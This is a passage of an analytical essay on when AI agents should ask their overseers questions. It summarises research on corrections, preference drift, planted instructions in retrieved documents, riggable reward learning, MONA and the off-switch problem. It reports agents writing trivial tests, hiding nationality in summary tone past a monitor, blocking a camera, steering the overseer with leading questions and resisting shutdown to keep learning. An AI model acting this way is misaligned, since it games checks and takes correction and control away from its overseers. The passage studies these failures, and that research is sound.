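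L > c · (1 − p) / p.

An expected loss of 0.06 from guessing is enough to justify asking ahead if the invoices have a 90 percent chance of arriving, but the loss has to exceed 4.5 if the chance is 10 percent. If the first invoice is ten times as important as the others, so that guessing about it has an expected loss of 3, the agent should ask ahead whenever the chance is above one in seven.

The agent may also be able to set the first invoice aside until the reply comes. If the delay loses 0.1, this plan gains 0.5 × (3 − 0.5 − 0.1) = 1.2 on average. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* (2021) recommends something similar for agents that are unsure of their goals. They may start on a plan with large consequences, but should pause to learn more about the goal before any single action that would destroy their options. If the agent can pause and the odds are even, asking early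 is worthwhile only if guessing and pausing would each lose more than 0.5.

### Questions that may become irrelevant

In some approaches to learning what a person wants, the agent asks its questions, settles on a goal and then pursues it. In an assistance game, the agent learns and works at the same time. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes this as a game in which an assistant and a user act in a shared environment and have the same reward function, which the assistant does not know at first. According to Shah and colleagues (2020), one benefit of assistance is that the agent can put off a question until the answer matters, which may never happen. *Combining Reward Information from Multiple Sources* also suggests that questions should be relevant and timely, so a household robot should not ask about wall paint while it is supposed to be baking a cake.

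A one-step rule can ask too much in such cases. Suppose an invoice arrives on Monday without its delivery note, and the agent has until Friday to deal with it. The probability of "pay" is 0.7, and a question costs 0.2. A correct answer is worth 0.3, so under the one-step rule the agent asks on Monday and gains 0.1. But there is a 60 percent chance that the supplier sends the note by Friday, which would settle the matter for free. If the agent waits and asks only if the note has not come, it gains

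(0.6 × 0.3) + (0.4 × 0.1) = 0.22.

The one-step rule compares asking now with acting now and leaves out the option of waiting. This does not contradict the copying argument, which assumed that the agent could not postpone the decision. But if the four-day delay reduced the value by more than 0.12, asking on Monday would be better.

### Corrections that arrive without a question

An overseer who sees a mistake may correct it without being asked. In the same example, suppose the overseer always notices a wrong payment and reverses it, and the time and trouble this takes reduce the value of the outcome from 1 to 0.6. Paying first then has an expected value of 0.7 + (0.3 × 0.6) = 0.88, while asking first gives 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. An agent using a one-step rule that ignores corrections would value paying first at only 0.7, so it would ask when it should pay.

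A long horizon does not strengthen the case for asking first here. If 20 invoices of the same kind are due, the agent learns what the overseer wants from the first one whether it asks or pays first, since a reliable overseer's silence is as informative as a correction. Paying first gives 19.88 and asking first gives 19.8, so the gap is still 0.08.

The result depends on the overseer noticing wrong payments. If the overseer catches each one only half the time, paying first is worth 0.79 for a single invoice, almost the same as asking. Over 20 invoices, an agent that starts with a wrong guess and relies on corrections alone makes an average of one uncaught mistake before the overseer catches one. The expected value of relying on corrections is 19.58, which is 0.22 less than that of asking. When corrections are unreliable, a long horizon once again favors asking.

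Nguyen-Hien and colleagues build this comparison into their assistant, REVOIR. It estimates two quantities:

- The value of acting is the expected reward from the action, plus what the assistant expects to gain by acting again after a correction, minus the effort of making the correction.
- The value of asking is the expected value of acting once the answer is in, minus the effort of reading the question and replying.

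The assistant asks only if the second is larger. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues tested this method, REVOIR, on ambiguous questions in two versions of the same task. In one, the conversation ended as soon as the assistant answered. In the other, a simulated user could correct a wrong answer. With a small language model, Llama-3.1-8B, REVOIR needed fewer clarifications when corrections were possible, even with each correction counted as a clarification. The total rose for every other method they compared. So each correction replaced more than one question on average, at least for an assistant that took corrections into account.

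They also ran REVOIR on simulated cooking tasks, where users had hidden preferences such as non-dairy milk. It satisfied 56 to 59 percent of the preferences, compared with 44 percent for a model that other researchers had trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. But the method cannot yet mix questions with the steps of a task, so REVOIR had to ask everything before it started cooking and could not save a question until it needed the answer.

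### What an agent learns from corrections

*Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) separately tests what questions and corrections contribute. The agent keeps short notes on what it learns about a user and looks them up for later tasks. One version could only ask questions before acting, another only received corrections after a mistake, and a third had both. The researchers trained each version on household robot tasks for 40 simulated users and on shopping tasks for 20, then tested it on new tasks without feedback, so it had to rely on its notes. They then changed the users' preferences and repeated the training and the test.

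| Version | Robot tasks | Robot tasks, after the change | Shopping | Shopping, after the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 32.3% | 44.8% | 27.8% | 27.0% |
| Questions only | 54.1% | 35.7% | 34.4% | 56.0% |
| Corrections only | 67.9% | 68.3% | 38.9% | 66.9% |
| Both | 70.5% | 68.8% | 41.3% | 70.3% |

Corrections taught the agent more than questions did, and adding questions to corrections raised the later success rate by less than four points. A likely reason is that an agent asks only when it notices that it is unsure, while an overseer can also correct it when it is confidently wrong. This is clearest in the robot tasks after the change, where the agent that could only ask stopped asking because its notes seemed to answer its questions. It did worse than an agent with no memory.

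On the first pass through the training tasks, though, the versions that could ask questions made far fewer mistakes than the one that had to wait for corrections. Whether to ask early therefore depends partly on how harmful the first mistakes are. Liang and colleagues do not penalize the agent for its mistakes or for taking up the user's time, so their results cannot show when asking early is better than waiting. Their simulated users also corrected every wrong choice, which real overseers will not do.

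They also prove bounds on the number of mistakes. They call a task ambiguous if, given what the agent knows, even the best guess has at least some fixed chance of being wrong. An agent that never asks makes mistakes in proportion to the number of ambiguous tasks. If it asks k questions about each one, and each question splits the possibilities evenly among m answers, the number of mistakes falls by a factor of about m^k. With 200 ambiguous tasks and three yes-or-no questions about each, it falls from around 200 to around 25, ignoring constants. That takes 600 questions, but the bound includes no penalty for asking them. It also treats the number of ambiguous tasks as fixed, although an agent that learns from corrections will meet fewer of them over time.

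Free information has a different effect if it arrives before the decision. *Does Free Information Provision Crowd Out Costly Information Acquisition?* reports an experiment in which 156 students guessed the color of a jar, knowing that 60 of its 100 balls matched that color. Each student saw four random draws for free and could buy up to five more. A student who has seen all four free draws, three of them red, is 69 percent sure the jar is red and would have to buy at least three more draws to have any chance of changing that guess. A student who has seen two red draws, with two free ones still to come, is also 69 percent sure, but a single bought draw can affect the final guess.

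As the theory predicts, students who leaned towards one color bought more draws when free ones were still to come. Those who were exactly undecided bought fewer. So an agent that expects a free hint before it pays an invoice should not automatically drop its question, because the hint and the answer may be useful only together. A correction after the payment is more likely to make the question unnecessary, because it can replace the answer.

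### Limited questions and tired overseers

Suppose the overseer will answer only one question a day, at a cost of 0.2. In the morning, the agent has an ordinary invoice for which an answer is worth 0.3. There is a 20 percent chance that an unrelated invoice with ten times the stakes will arrive in the afternoon, and an answer would then be worth 3. An agent following the one-step rule asks in the morning and gains 0.1. Saving the question for the afternoon gains 0.2 × (3 − 0.2) = 0.56 on average. Asking in the morning rules out asking later, so its full cost is 0.2 + 0.56 = 0.76.

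Asking early can be better when the agent can reuse the answer. If the morning's invoice is the first of ten of the same kind, the answer is worth 3, so the agent should ask at once.

Tiredness works much like a fixed limit. Suppose the overseer is always right at the start of the day, but each question lowers the accuracy of later answers by five percentage points. The agent has an ordinary invoice now and will certainly get the large one later. Asking about the ordinary invoice gains 0.1, so an agent following the one-step rule asks. This lowers the overseer's accuracy on the large invoice to 95 percent and the value of that answer from 3 to 2.5, so the agent loses 0.5 later to gain 0.1 now.

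This is a reason to skip minor questions, but not always a reason to wait. If the agent already had both invoices, it should ask about the large one first, while the overseer is fresh.

There is little direct evidence on how the burden of questions grows. Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, a collection of long tasks with details missing from the instructions, point out that too many questions erode the person's trust in the agent. This loss of trust builds up, but they leave weighing it against the value of an answer to later research. Anthropic's test of permission prompts, described earlier, suggests that accuracy can drop a good deal over a session, but it doesn't show how much more burdensome each prompt became. The other 2026 studies in this section do not model an overseer who gets tired.

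### Several agents, one person

Attention also becomes scarce when one person oversees many agents. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models this. Each agent has one task and lacks one fact. In each period, it can search old records for the fact or do work that doesn't depend on it, even while a question to the person is pending. The person is available only some of the time and answers at most one question per period. Delays, searches, notifications and answers each carry a penalty.

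When several agents share one overseer, each answer delays the other agents that are waiting. Suppose the person is available in half of the periods, and two agents cannot continue without an answer. Each period of delay reduces the value of the first agent's task by 4 and the second's by 1. The person should answer the first agent first, which makes the second wait two periods longer on average and reduces the total value by 2. An agent that considers only its own task ignores this effect and asks too often.

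In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks each, a policy that treated every agent as if it had the person to itself used 2.67 answers per case, compared with 2.55 for the best possible policy. Its costs were 1.2 percent above the minimum on average and 21 percent above it in the worst case. The problem grows with the number of agents. Wang, Liu and Wang designed a policy that estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other, and it saved 2.3 percent with four tasks and 12.1 percent with 48.

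The policies were also tested on language-model agents that had to choose suppliers. When the person was available only a quarter of the time and searching had a high cost, the policy that ignored the other agents asked about all four tasks and never searched. The pairwise policy averaged three questions and 3.6 searches, because a successful search also leaves the person free to help another agent. Its average cost was 40.3, compared with 46.6 for the policy that ignored the other agents. The size of this reduction is uncertain because there were only ten trials and their results varied widely.

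An agent cannot work out the priority of its question from its own task alone. In one of their examples, an urgent task lacks a fact that is probably in the records, and a less urgent task lacks one that probably is not. The person should answer the urgent question first. If a third task turns up that only the person can resolve, the less urgent question should come before the urgent one. The agent with the urgent task should search the records instead, since it will probably find the fact and leave the person free for the third task.

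### Why other work favors asking sooner

Wang, Liu and Wang prove that an agent with plenty of other work can do better by not putting off its question. In their example, a period of delay, a notification and an answer each cost 1, while a search costs 0.1. The person is available half the time. There is a 50 percent chance that the missing fact is in the records, and one search is enough to find out. The table gives the expected total cost for a single agent, and the lower number in each row marks the better choice.

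| Other work left | Search first, ask if that fails | Ask first, search if the person is unavailable |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.10 | 3.30 |
| One period | 3.60 | 3.55 |

An agent with no other work loses little by searching before it asks, and the search may spare the person an interruption. If the agent has other work, each search takes up a period it could have spent on that work, whereas an answer can arrive while it is working. The agent should therefore ask first, which raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50 to 75 percent. When repeated searches were allowed, one more period of other work increased the expected number of answers in at least 88 percent of the settings examined.

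Asking first is better here only because the agent can withdraw its question if a search succeeds before the person replies. If it had to stop searching once it asked, searching first would be better, at a cost of 3.60. Being able to withdraw questions therefore lowers the total cost slightly but gives the person more to answer. Like the earlier example of narrow and broad questions, this is a reason not to judge an agent by how often it asks.

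The agents in this model never act on a guess, and each answer applies to only one task. Asking sooner therefore helps only by saving time the agent would otherwise spend searching or waiting.

### How quickly an answer loses its value

An agent can sensibly wait to ask until it needs the answer, but if it waits any longer, it has to work on a guess. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) measured how much this delay matters within a single task in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*. They took 84 tasks from the collection by Pu and colleagues, each with a detail missing from the instructions, and supplied the detail after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 percent of the usual number of steps. For comparison, they ran each task with complete instructions and with the detail missing throughout. The agents could not ask for the detail.

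The missing detail might be the goal, such as what a report should contain, or an input, such as which file to use. The table shows the share of tasks an agent completed in at least one of three attempts. MCP-Atlas contains short tasks that use software tools, and SWE-Bench Pro contains code repairs.

| Missing detail | Complete instructions | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never told |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
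| Goal, MCP-Atlas | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, MCP-Atlas | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, SWE-Bench Pro | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |

Gulati and colleagues attribute the decline to commitment. Once the agent has done work that depends on the missing detail, the answer can no longer improve that work. On the tool tasks, knowing the goal from the start raised the success rate by 0.40. Learning it after 10 percent of the steps still raised the rate by 0.38, but learning it after 30 percent raised it by only 0.10. These tasks take 6 to 20 steps, so the agent had to learn the goal within its first step or two to get nearly the full gain.

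They conclude that information about inputs stays useful for longer, until about halfway through, but their figures for the tool tasks hardly support this. Knowing the input from the start was worth 0.24, and by 30 percent of the way through only 0.03 of that remained, a smaller share than for the goal. The figures also don't support the general claim in their abstract that an answer after the midpoint is worse than none. This was true of inputs on the tool tasks, where success fell from 0.33 to 0.25 when the detail came at the very end. But on the code repairs, an answer 90 percent of the way through still helped with goals, inputs and constraints.

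The type of task seems to matter at least as much as the type of detail. Some of the code repairs usually take only one step, though, so for those repairs all five "times" were the same moment, which makes the decline look gentler than it is. Each row is also based on only 18 to 28 combinations of task and model. On a third set of tasks, which simulate office work, agents failed so often that the timing of goal information made no clear difference.

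The experiment measures the harm from late answers but not the benefit of waiting. The researchers supplied every detail without penalty, so an agent gained nothing by finding a detail on its own or learning that it did not matter. The results are consistent with the ten-or-never example, in which the agent should wait to ask until the first case arises but has a reason to get the answer before it acts.

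Gulati and colleagues also let three models from late 2025 ask their own questions during 300 sessions of office work. GPT-5.2 asked in 52 percent of its sessions, and its first question came 43 percent of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23 percent, on average at the halfway point, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. If clarifying goals loses its value as quickly in office work as it did in the tool tasks, GPT-5.2 and Claude asked about goals far too late. GPT-5.2 asked more often and slightly earlier than Claude but completed 3 percent of its sessions, compared with Claude's 11 percent. The models differ in too many other ways for this to show whose questions were better.

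## When the overseer changes or can be influenced

So far we have assumed that the overseer has a fixed view for the agent to discover. In practice, people change their minds, and how an agent asks can affect the answer.

### Answers that go out of date

In the basic invoice example, the overseer's answer is perfect, the query cost is 0.5 and the probability of "pay" is 0.7. Suppose that after each invoice there is a 10 percent chance that the overseer reconsiders, and that the new view is again "pay" with probability 0.7. The chance that the overseer has not reconsidered an answer k invoices later is 0.9^k.

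The answer is worth 0.30 on the invoice the agent asks about, 0.26 on the next and 0.13 on the fifth after the one asked about. Twelve invoices after a "hold" answer, the probability of "hold" has fallen just below one half, so the agent goes back to paying and the old answer is worth nothing. The total gain is 1.57 however many invoices follow, about what an answer would be worth over five invoices if the overseer never changed. An explanation of the policy that costs 5 would be well worth it over 100 invoices with a fixed overseer, but it is never worthwhile with this changing one.

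The agent also has to keep asking. With a fixed overseer, it would ask once and have a net gain of 29.5 over 100 invoices. With this overseer, the best regular interval is every six invoices, for a net gain of about 12.5. The agent could do slightly better by asking again sooner after "hold" than after "pay", because this overseer's view is "pay" most of the time. Five invoices after an answer, the chance that the overseer has the opposite view is 29 percent if the answer was "hold" and 12 percent if it was "pay".

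Drift narrows the gap between the one-step rule and a rule that counts later decisions, because each answer stays useful for fewer of them. It can also make a one-step agent ask again when it would otherwise have stopped for good. At a query cost of 0.2, such an agent asks about the first invoice, then again four invoices after a "hold" answer or eleven after a "pay" answer. By then its doubt has grown enough to justify asking for the sake of the current invoice alone. The agent asks again only if its model allows for change. Otherwise it can keep trusting old answers, as the household robots described earlier did.

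### A change of mind or a planted instruction

An agent that expects its overseer to change has to decide which contradictions reflect real changes. *CAPTURE* (Hossain, Shayoni and Morol, 2026) gives the example of an assistant that has recorded that its user likes detailed explanations, and then reads that the user wants short summaries without code. The user may have moved to a management job, may want brevity only in certain meetings, or may be joking. An attacker may also have put the sentence in a document the assistant retrieved.

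The system keeps what it learns about the user in separate layers that fade at different rates. Without a learned adjustment, confidence in a stable trait halves in about 69 days, in a preference tied to one project in 7 days, and in a passing goal in a day and a half. When a new statement arrives, the system can keep the old belief, replace it, limit it to a particular setting, add a new belief alongside it, set the statement aside until something confirms it, or ask the user.

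Hossain and colleagues prove that asking beats any rule that decides without asking if

query cost + chance that the user's answer is wrong < chance of misjudging the statement without asking,

where the cost is a fraction of the loss from one mistake. If the agent would misjudge 20 percent of such statements and users answer wrongly 5 percent of the time, a question is worthwhile at any cost below 0.15. This is a one-step condition, since it counts a mistake once. A false entry in memory can spoil many later decisions, so the true limit on the query cost may be considerably higher. The system itself asks when its uncertainty passes a threshold, which the researchers set so that it asks at most once in twelve interactions.

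The table gives results on 480 simulated episodes. The adaptive attacker has access to the trained model and searches for wording that will get past it.

| Method | Genuine changes followed | Planted claims that succeeded | Same, adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the most recent statement | 85.7% | 51.6% | Not tested |
| Trust only what comes from the user | 74.1% | 20.0% | 22.1% |
| Simpler model with the same training labels | 82.1% | 15.9% | 27.9% |
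| CAPTURE | 83.5% | 11.5% | 24.7% |

A method that trusts only the user's own messages can be fooled when the user pastes in a passage that an attacker wrote, which worked 43.6 percent of the time. Asking questions helped the system modestly. Without them, it followed 3.6 percentage points fewer of the genuine changes. Hossain and colleagues also replayed the histories of 40 real people who had used an assistant for two to three weeks, and the system kept most of its advantage. In that test, the answers to its questions came from stored labels and were always correct, so the result doesn't show how well real users would answer.

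### When the overseer model is wrong

Good's theorem, that learning more never looks harmful in advance, does not protect an agent that overrates its overseer. Suppose the agent thinks the overseer answers correctly nine times in ten, but the overseer misunderstands the question and is right only six times in ten. The agent expects an answer to raise its success rate from 70 to 90 percent, but following it lowers the rate to 60 percent. At a query cost of 0.5, an agent using the one-step rule never asks, because it expects to gain only 0.2, so it avoids the harm by luck. An agent that counts the benefit over 100 invoices expects a net gain of 19.5 from one answer. It asks, applies the answer to every invoice, and loses 10.5 on average. Both the expected gain and the actual loss grow with the number of invoices.

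A check question could expose this overseer only if the agent's model includes the possibility that the overseer is unreliable. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) examines errors that no answer can correct. In its example, an agent chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky one worth 2 or −50, depending on what the human wants. In one case in ten, a programming error reverses a sign, so the agent counts the −50 as +54. An agent with this error can learn exactly what the human wants and will still take the risky action, which it values above the safe one in both cases. The −50 outcome happens 5 percent of the time and lowers the average result by 2.5, making it negative whatever instructions the human gives.

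Adding an off switch doesn't help if the agent decides for itself whether to obey it, because the same error makes obeying look like a mistake. When Carey hard-codes the agent to shut down on command, the human can achieve an average of 0.9. The benefit disappears if the agent can avoid situations where the human can give the command.

Milder errors can matter too. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) simulated a robot that infers what the human wants from their orders, then does what it thinks best. When its model of what the human wants was correct, the robot did better than one that simply obeyed, because the human sometimes gave poor orders. When the model left out some of the things the human cared about, the robot became overconfident, disobeyed too often, and could do worse than the obedient robot. Adding irrelevant features to the model made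 the robot more obedient, so Milli and colleagues suggest that designers err on the side of including more features.

They also note that a robot relying on the single best-fitting explanation of its orders should almost always follow the first order, so an early refusal suggests that its model lacks something. Random audits can also reveal that predictions are failing, though Carey points out that a system built to detect some kinds of modelling error remains exposed to the others.

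### Questions that change the answer

Suppose the agent can word its question in two ways. If it asks neutrally how to handle invoices with a missing document, the overseer gives a rule with exceptions, and the agent needs five follow-up questions at 0.5 each to apply it. If it asks "Shall I just pay these from now on?", the overseer says "always pay". Both replies settle the current invoice.

If the designers score the agent by how well its actions agree with the rule the overseer stated, both wordings lead to perfect agreement, but the leading one saves 5 × 0.5 = 2.5. An agent that looks ahead will therefore ask the leading question. An agent that counts only the present invoice is indifferent, because the follow-up questions all come later. This indifference is weak protection, because the agent would also prefer the leading question if it were slightly quicker to answer.

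The overseer may be much worse off. If the rule with exceptions would have held 6 of the next 20 invoices, the leading question saves 2.5 in query costs and causes 6 wrong payments. The agent also learns nothing about what the overseer wants, because it knew the leading question would produce "always pay" regardless. The reply's value of information is therefore zero. The leading question scores well only because the score counts whatever the overseer says as correct by definition.

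Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, state a condition that rules out this kind of steering. A reward function assigns a score to every possible course of events, and a learning process determines which reward function the agent will end up with, given everything that has happened. The process is unriggable if

E[final reward function | history so far, policy π] is the same for every policy π.

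The agent may become more certain, but its choice of actions cannot shift the average outcome of its learning. The invoice agent violates this condition because one wording always leads to "always pay" and the other never does.

Even an unriggable process can go wrong. In an example from Armstrong and colleagues, a coin toss decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent receives 1 if its side wins. Before the toss, it can swap the rewards so that it receives 1 if its side loses. Each color is still equally likely to be rewarded, so the average is unchanged, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stricter condition, calling a process uninfluenceable if the correct reward function depends only on facts about the world that the agent's actions do not affect. Learning then consists of finding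 out those facts. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable. The reverse also holds, as far as the average is concerned, if the set of possible worlds is large enough.

An experiment tested these ideas on a small grid, where an agent asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor. Collecting money is worth 10 to a banker, collecting a stethoscope is worth 1 to a doctor, and every step subtracts 0.1. The standard agent adopts the career named by the first parent it asks. If it asks neither, it gives each career equal weight. The mother's answer is the correct one, and a "counterfactual" agent pursues the career she would name if asked.

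| What the agents know in advance | What the standard agent does | Its own score | Its true score | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mother will say banker, the father doctor | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both will say doctor | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Nothing about either answer | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

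The standard agent thus asks a pointless question in the first case, because it already knows what the mother will say but needs her to say it before the reward counts. In the second case, it avoids a useful question because it knows that asking would commit it to the less profitable career. Neither mistake comes from looking too few or too many steps ahead.

The counterfactual method can make any learning process uninfluenceable. The designers choose a default policy and tell the agent to pursue the goal it would have learned by following that policy. In the invoice example, the default could be to ask the neutral question. The agent could still ask the leading question, but the reply would not change its goal.

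### Which version of the overseer counts

Fixing the target in this way is harder when the overseer may legitimately change. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. The first conspiracy video scores −100 by Bob's original values. Once he has changed, he rates each further one at +100. If Bob's values at the time determine each score, a system that plans more than two steps ahead will always choose to change him.

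Scoring everything by Bob's original values would prevent this, but it would also lock those values in. If he were already a conspiracy theorist, the system would work to keep him one. Similarly, an invoice agent that aimed only to match the overseer's first answer would ignore even sensible policy changes. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which preferences count, and find that all of them either reward some unwanted influence or make the system so cautious that it should do nothing in many settings.

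They regard a shorter horizon as a useful but imperfect remedy. Under weak conditions, a system that maximizes moment-to-moment ratings always has an incentive to influence the user if its horizon is long enough. Shortening the horizon removes some of these incentives but can create others, because a quick change that raises ratings immediately may then look better than a slower one.

### Limiting how far ahead the agent optimizes

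The most developed case for a short horizon is a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, want to stop agents from learning plans that earn high reward over several steps in ways their designers would reject. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits each action with all the reward that follows it. MONA credits it only with

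immediate reward + approval,

where approval is the overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The overseer makes this forecast without seeing what the action actually leads to. The agent can still learn long plans, but only one step at a time and only where each step makes sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has no incentive to control later states or later rewards, though it does have one to win approval for its present action.

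They compared the two methods in three settings:

- A language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but trivially easy to pass. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests and did better on a separate set of thorough ones.
- A language model summarized loan applications without mentioning nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The researchers had built the data so that nationality predicted the right answer perfectly. With ordinary training, the model learned to hide nationality in the tone of its summaries, where a monitor did not detect it. With MONA, it did about as well as anyone could without knowing nationality.
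- In a grid game called Camera Dropbox, an agent should push one box into a hole. With a long horizon, it learned to block a camera first so that it could score with two boxes. With MONA, it pushed in one box as intended.

The protection depends on how the overseer decides what to approve. When the researchers based approval in the loan task on what a fixed copy of the model later decided, the hidden signals returned. Poor forecasts can also keep the agent from finishing its task. In the grid game, an agent with noisy approval needed a longer horizon to finish, though it usually succeeded without cheating over an intermediate range of horizons.

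In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact approval signal with a trained predictor. In the original data, the agent cheated in 91.5 percent of runs with ordinary training and in none with MONA, which produced the intended behavior 99.9 percent of the time. With Heath's best predictor, the agent never cheated either, but it showed the intended behavior only 11.9 percent of the time. This agent trained for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, so much of the shortfall may come from the short training.

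None of these experiments involved questions to an overseer, but the method applies to them too. With no approval, a short-sighted agent in the basic invoice example values a question at −0.2 and doesn't ask. An overseer who expects 19 more invoices could add approval worth 0.3 × 19 = 5.7, and the agent would then ask. The overseer, instead of the agent, has to estimate the question's long-run value.

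An agent trained with MONA would probably not learn to ask some useful questions. An overseer may well disapprove of a check question, since the agent appears to be wasting time on something it already knows. Farquhar and colleagues accept this kind of loss in general. Their example is "Move 37", which the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts thought the move was a blunder, but it turned out to be brilliant, and an agent trained with MONA would be unlikely to learn it. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. MONA also would not prevent every leading question, because an overseer who wants fewer interruptions may immediately approve of "Shall I just pay these from now on?"

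A critic could reply that the scoring is at fault and that foresight is harmless once the score is right. The invoice example supports this. If the score counts the payments the overseer would have wanted under the neutral rule, the leading question has a net value of 2.5 − 6 = −3.5, so an agent that looks 20 invoices ahead avoids it. The grid results also support it, since the counterfactual agent plans as far ahead as the standard one and does better in every row of the table.

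That reply is right about where the incentive comes from, but acting on it is hard because the designers have to specify in advance what counts as a neutral question and how the overseer would have answered it. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a learning process that people can modify as it runs will almost certainly be riggable. Limiting the horizon is most useful when the designers do not trust their score, but it gives up learning that a good score would have made safe.

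### When there is nothing left to ask

If the agent's model is sound and its learning goes well, it can eventually predict every reply. Answers are then worth nothing to it, so even the smallest penalty for asking rules out a query. The one-step and long-run rules agree here, though an agent using the long-run rule may reach this point sooner because it asked more at the start.

In the off-switch game, an agent's reason for accepting correction also weakens as the agent becomes more certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculate how much the robot gains by letting a human who always chooses correctly veto its action. The gain is the smaller of the expected benefit from cases where the action is good and the expected harm from cases where it is bad. Suppose an action is worth 1 with probability 0.9 and −1 with probability 0.1, while being switched off is worth 0. Acting at once has an expected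 value of 0.8 and waiting for the human has 0.9, so deferring gains 0.1. If the robot is 99.9 percent sure that the action is good, deferring gains 0.001.

Because the gain is so small, the human has to be almost perfect. Deferring is better only when the human is less likely than the robot to choose wrongly. A robot that is 99.9 percent sure will defer only to someone who is wrong less than once in a thousand choices. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also find that an agent will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about the human's utility.

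Designers could try to keep the robot artificially unsure, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that this makes it less useful, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. They also note that the human is the only source of information in their game. If the robot had other sources, it might disable the off switch, learn what it needed from them and then decide.

The essay *updated deference* develops this last point into the objection known as fully updated deference. An agent that is unsure of its goal may do better by avoiding shutdown than by allowing it, even though people know something about the goal that it does not. It could learn what they know by watching them, and then pursue the goal itself. If it can foresee this, it has a reason to resist shutdown now, while it is still uncertain.

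Suppose an agent's best guess is worth 0.6, and it expects its human overseers to achieve 0.8 if they switch it off and do the job themselves. Learning first and acting afterwards is worth 1, minus 0.1 for the delay, or 0.9. An agent that considers only acting now or being switched off accepts the shutdown, since 0.8 is more than 0.6. An agent that plans ahead also considers learning first, and it resists the shutdown because 0.9 is more than 0.8. The foresight that leads an agent to ask enough early questions can therefore also lead it to resist shutdown so that it can keep learning.

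*updated deference* considers two simple fixes and rejects both. The designers could make the agent believe that watching people will teach it nothing about the goal, but then it would also have no reason to think that people will serve the goal well after switching it off. Or they could give it uncertainty that no evidence can resolve, but then it would act on the average of the remaining possibilities, exactly as if that average were a fixed goal.

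Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) reports an exchange on the subject between Stuart Russell, one of the researchers behind the off-switch game, and Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Russell replied that the agent becomes certain of a terrible goal only if its designers initially gave the true goal zero probability. He said that an agent with broader starting beliefs will act cautiously and ask permission. Continuing to observe might itself do harm, so the agent should let people veto that too. He added that if the agent's goal ended up only slightly wrong, people would probably still be far better off than without its help.

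Yudkowsky answered that an agent can stop learning before it is certain. It stops when the benefit of more evidence no longer justifies gathering it, and it can predict when that will happen. He expects that by then, any learning rule people now know how to write down would have settled on something far from what they value. According to the post, the crux is whether the agent's model of human values could be wrong in a way that no evidence would correct.

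Carey's sign error is a small example of such a model. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how likely it is in a system with a broad starting belief. The long-run rule tells the agent to stop asking at the same point Yudkowsky describes. If the agent's model is sound, little is lost by stopping there. If the model is wrong in a way the agent cannot represent, the agent stops just as confidently, and the overseer loses one of the main ways to notice the error.

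Some researchers therefore look for a reason to defer that does not depend on uncertainty. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) proposes a way to modify any goal, even one unrelated to a person's preferences, so that the agent accepts updates to it. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses at each step between acting alone and asking, and its reason to ask comes from the rewards it learns. Either approach would keep an agent open to correction after its value of information had fallen to zero, if the designers specified the new goal or the rewards correctly.

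An overseer who may change never becomes fully predictable, which gives an agent another reason to keep asking. An agent that is certain its overseer never changes will treat every later objection as a mistake.
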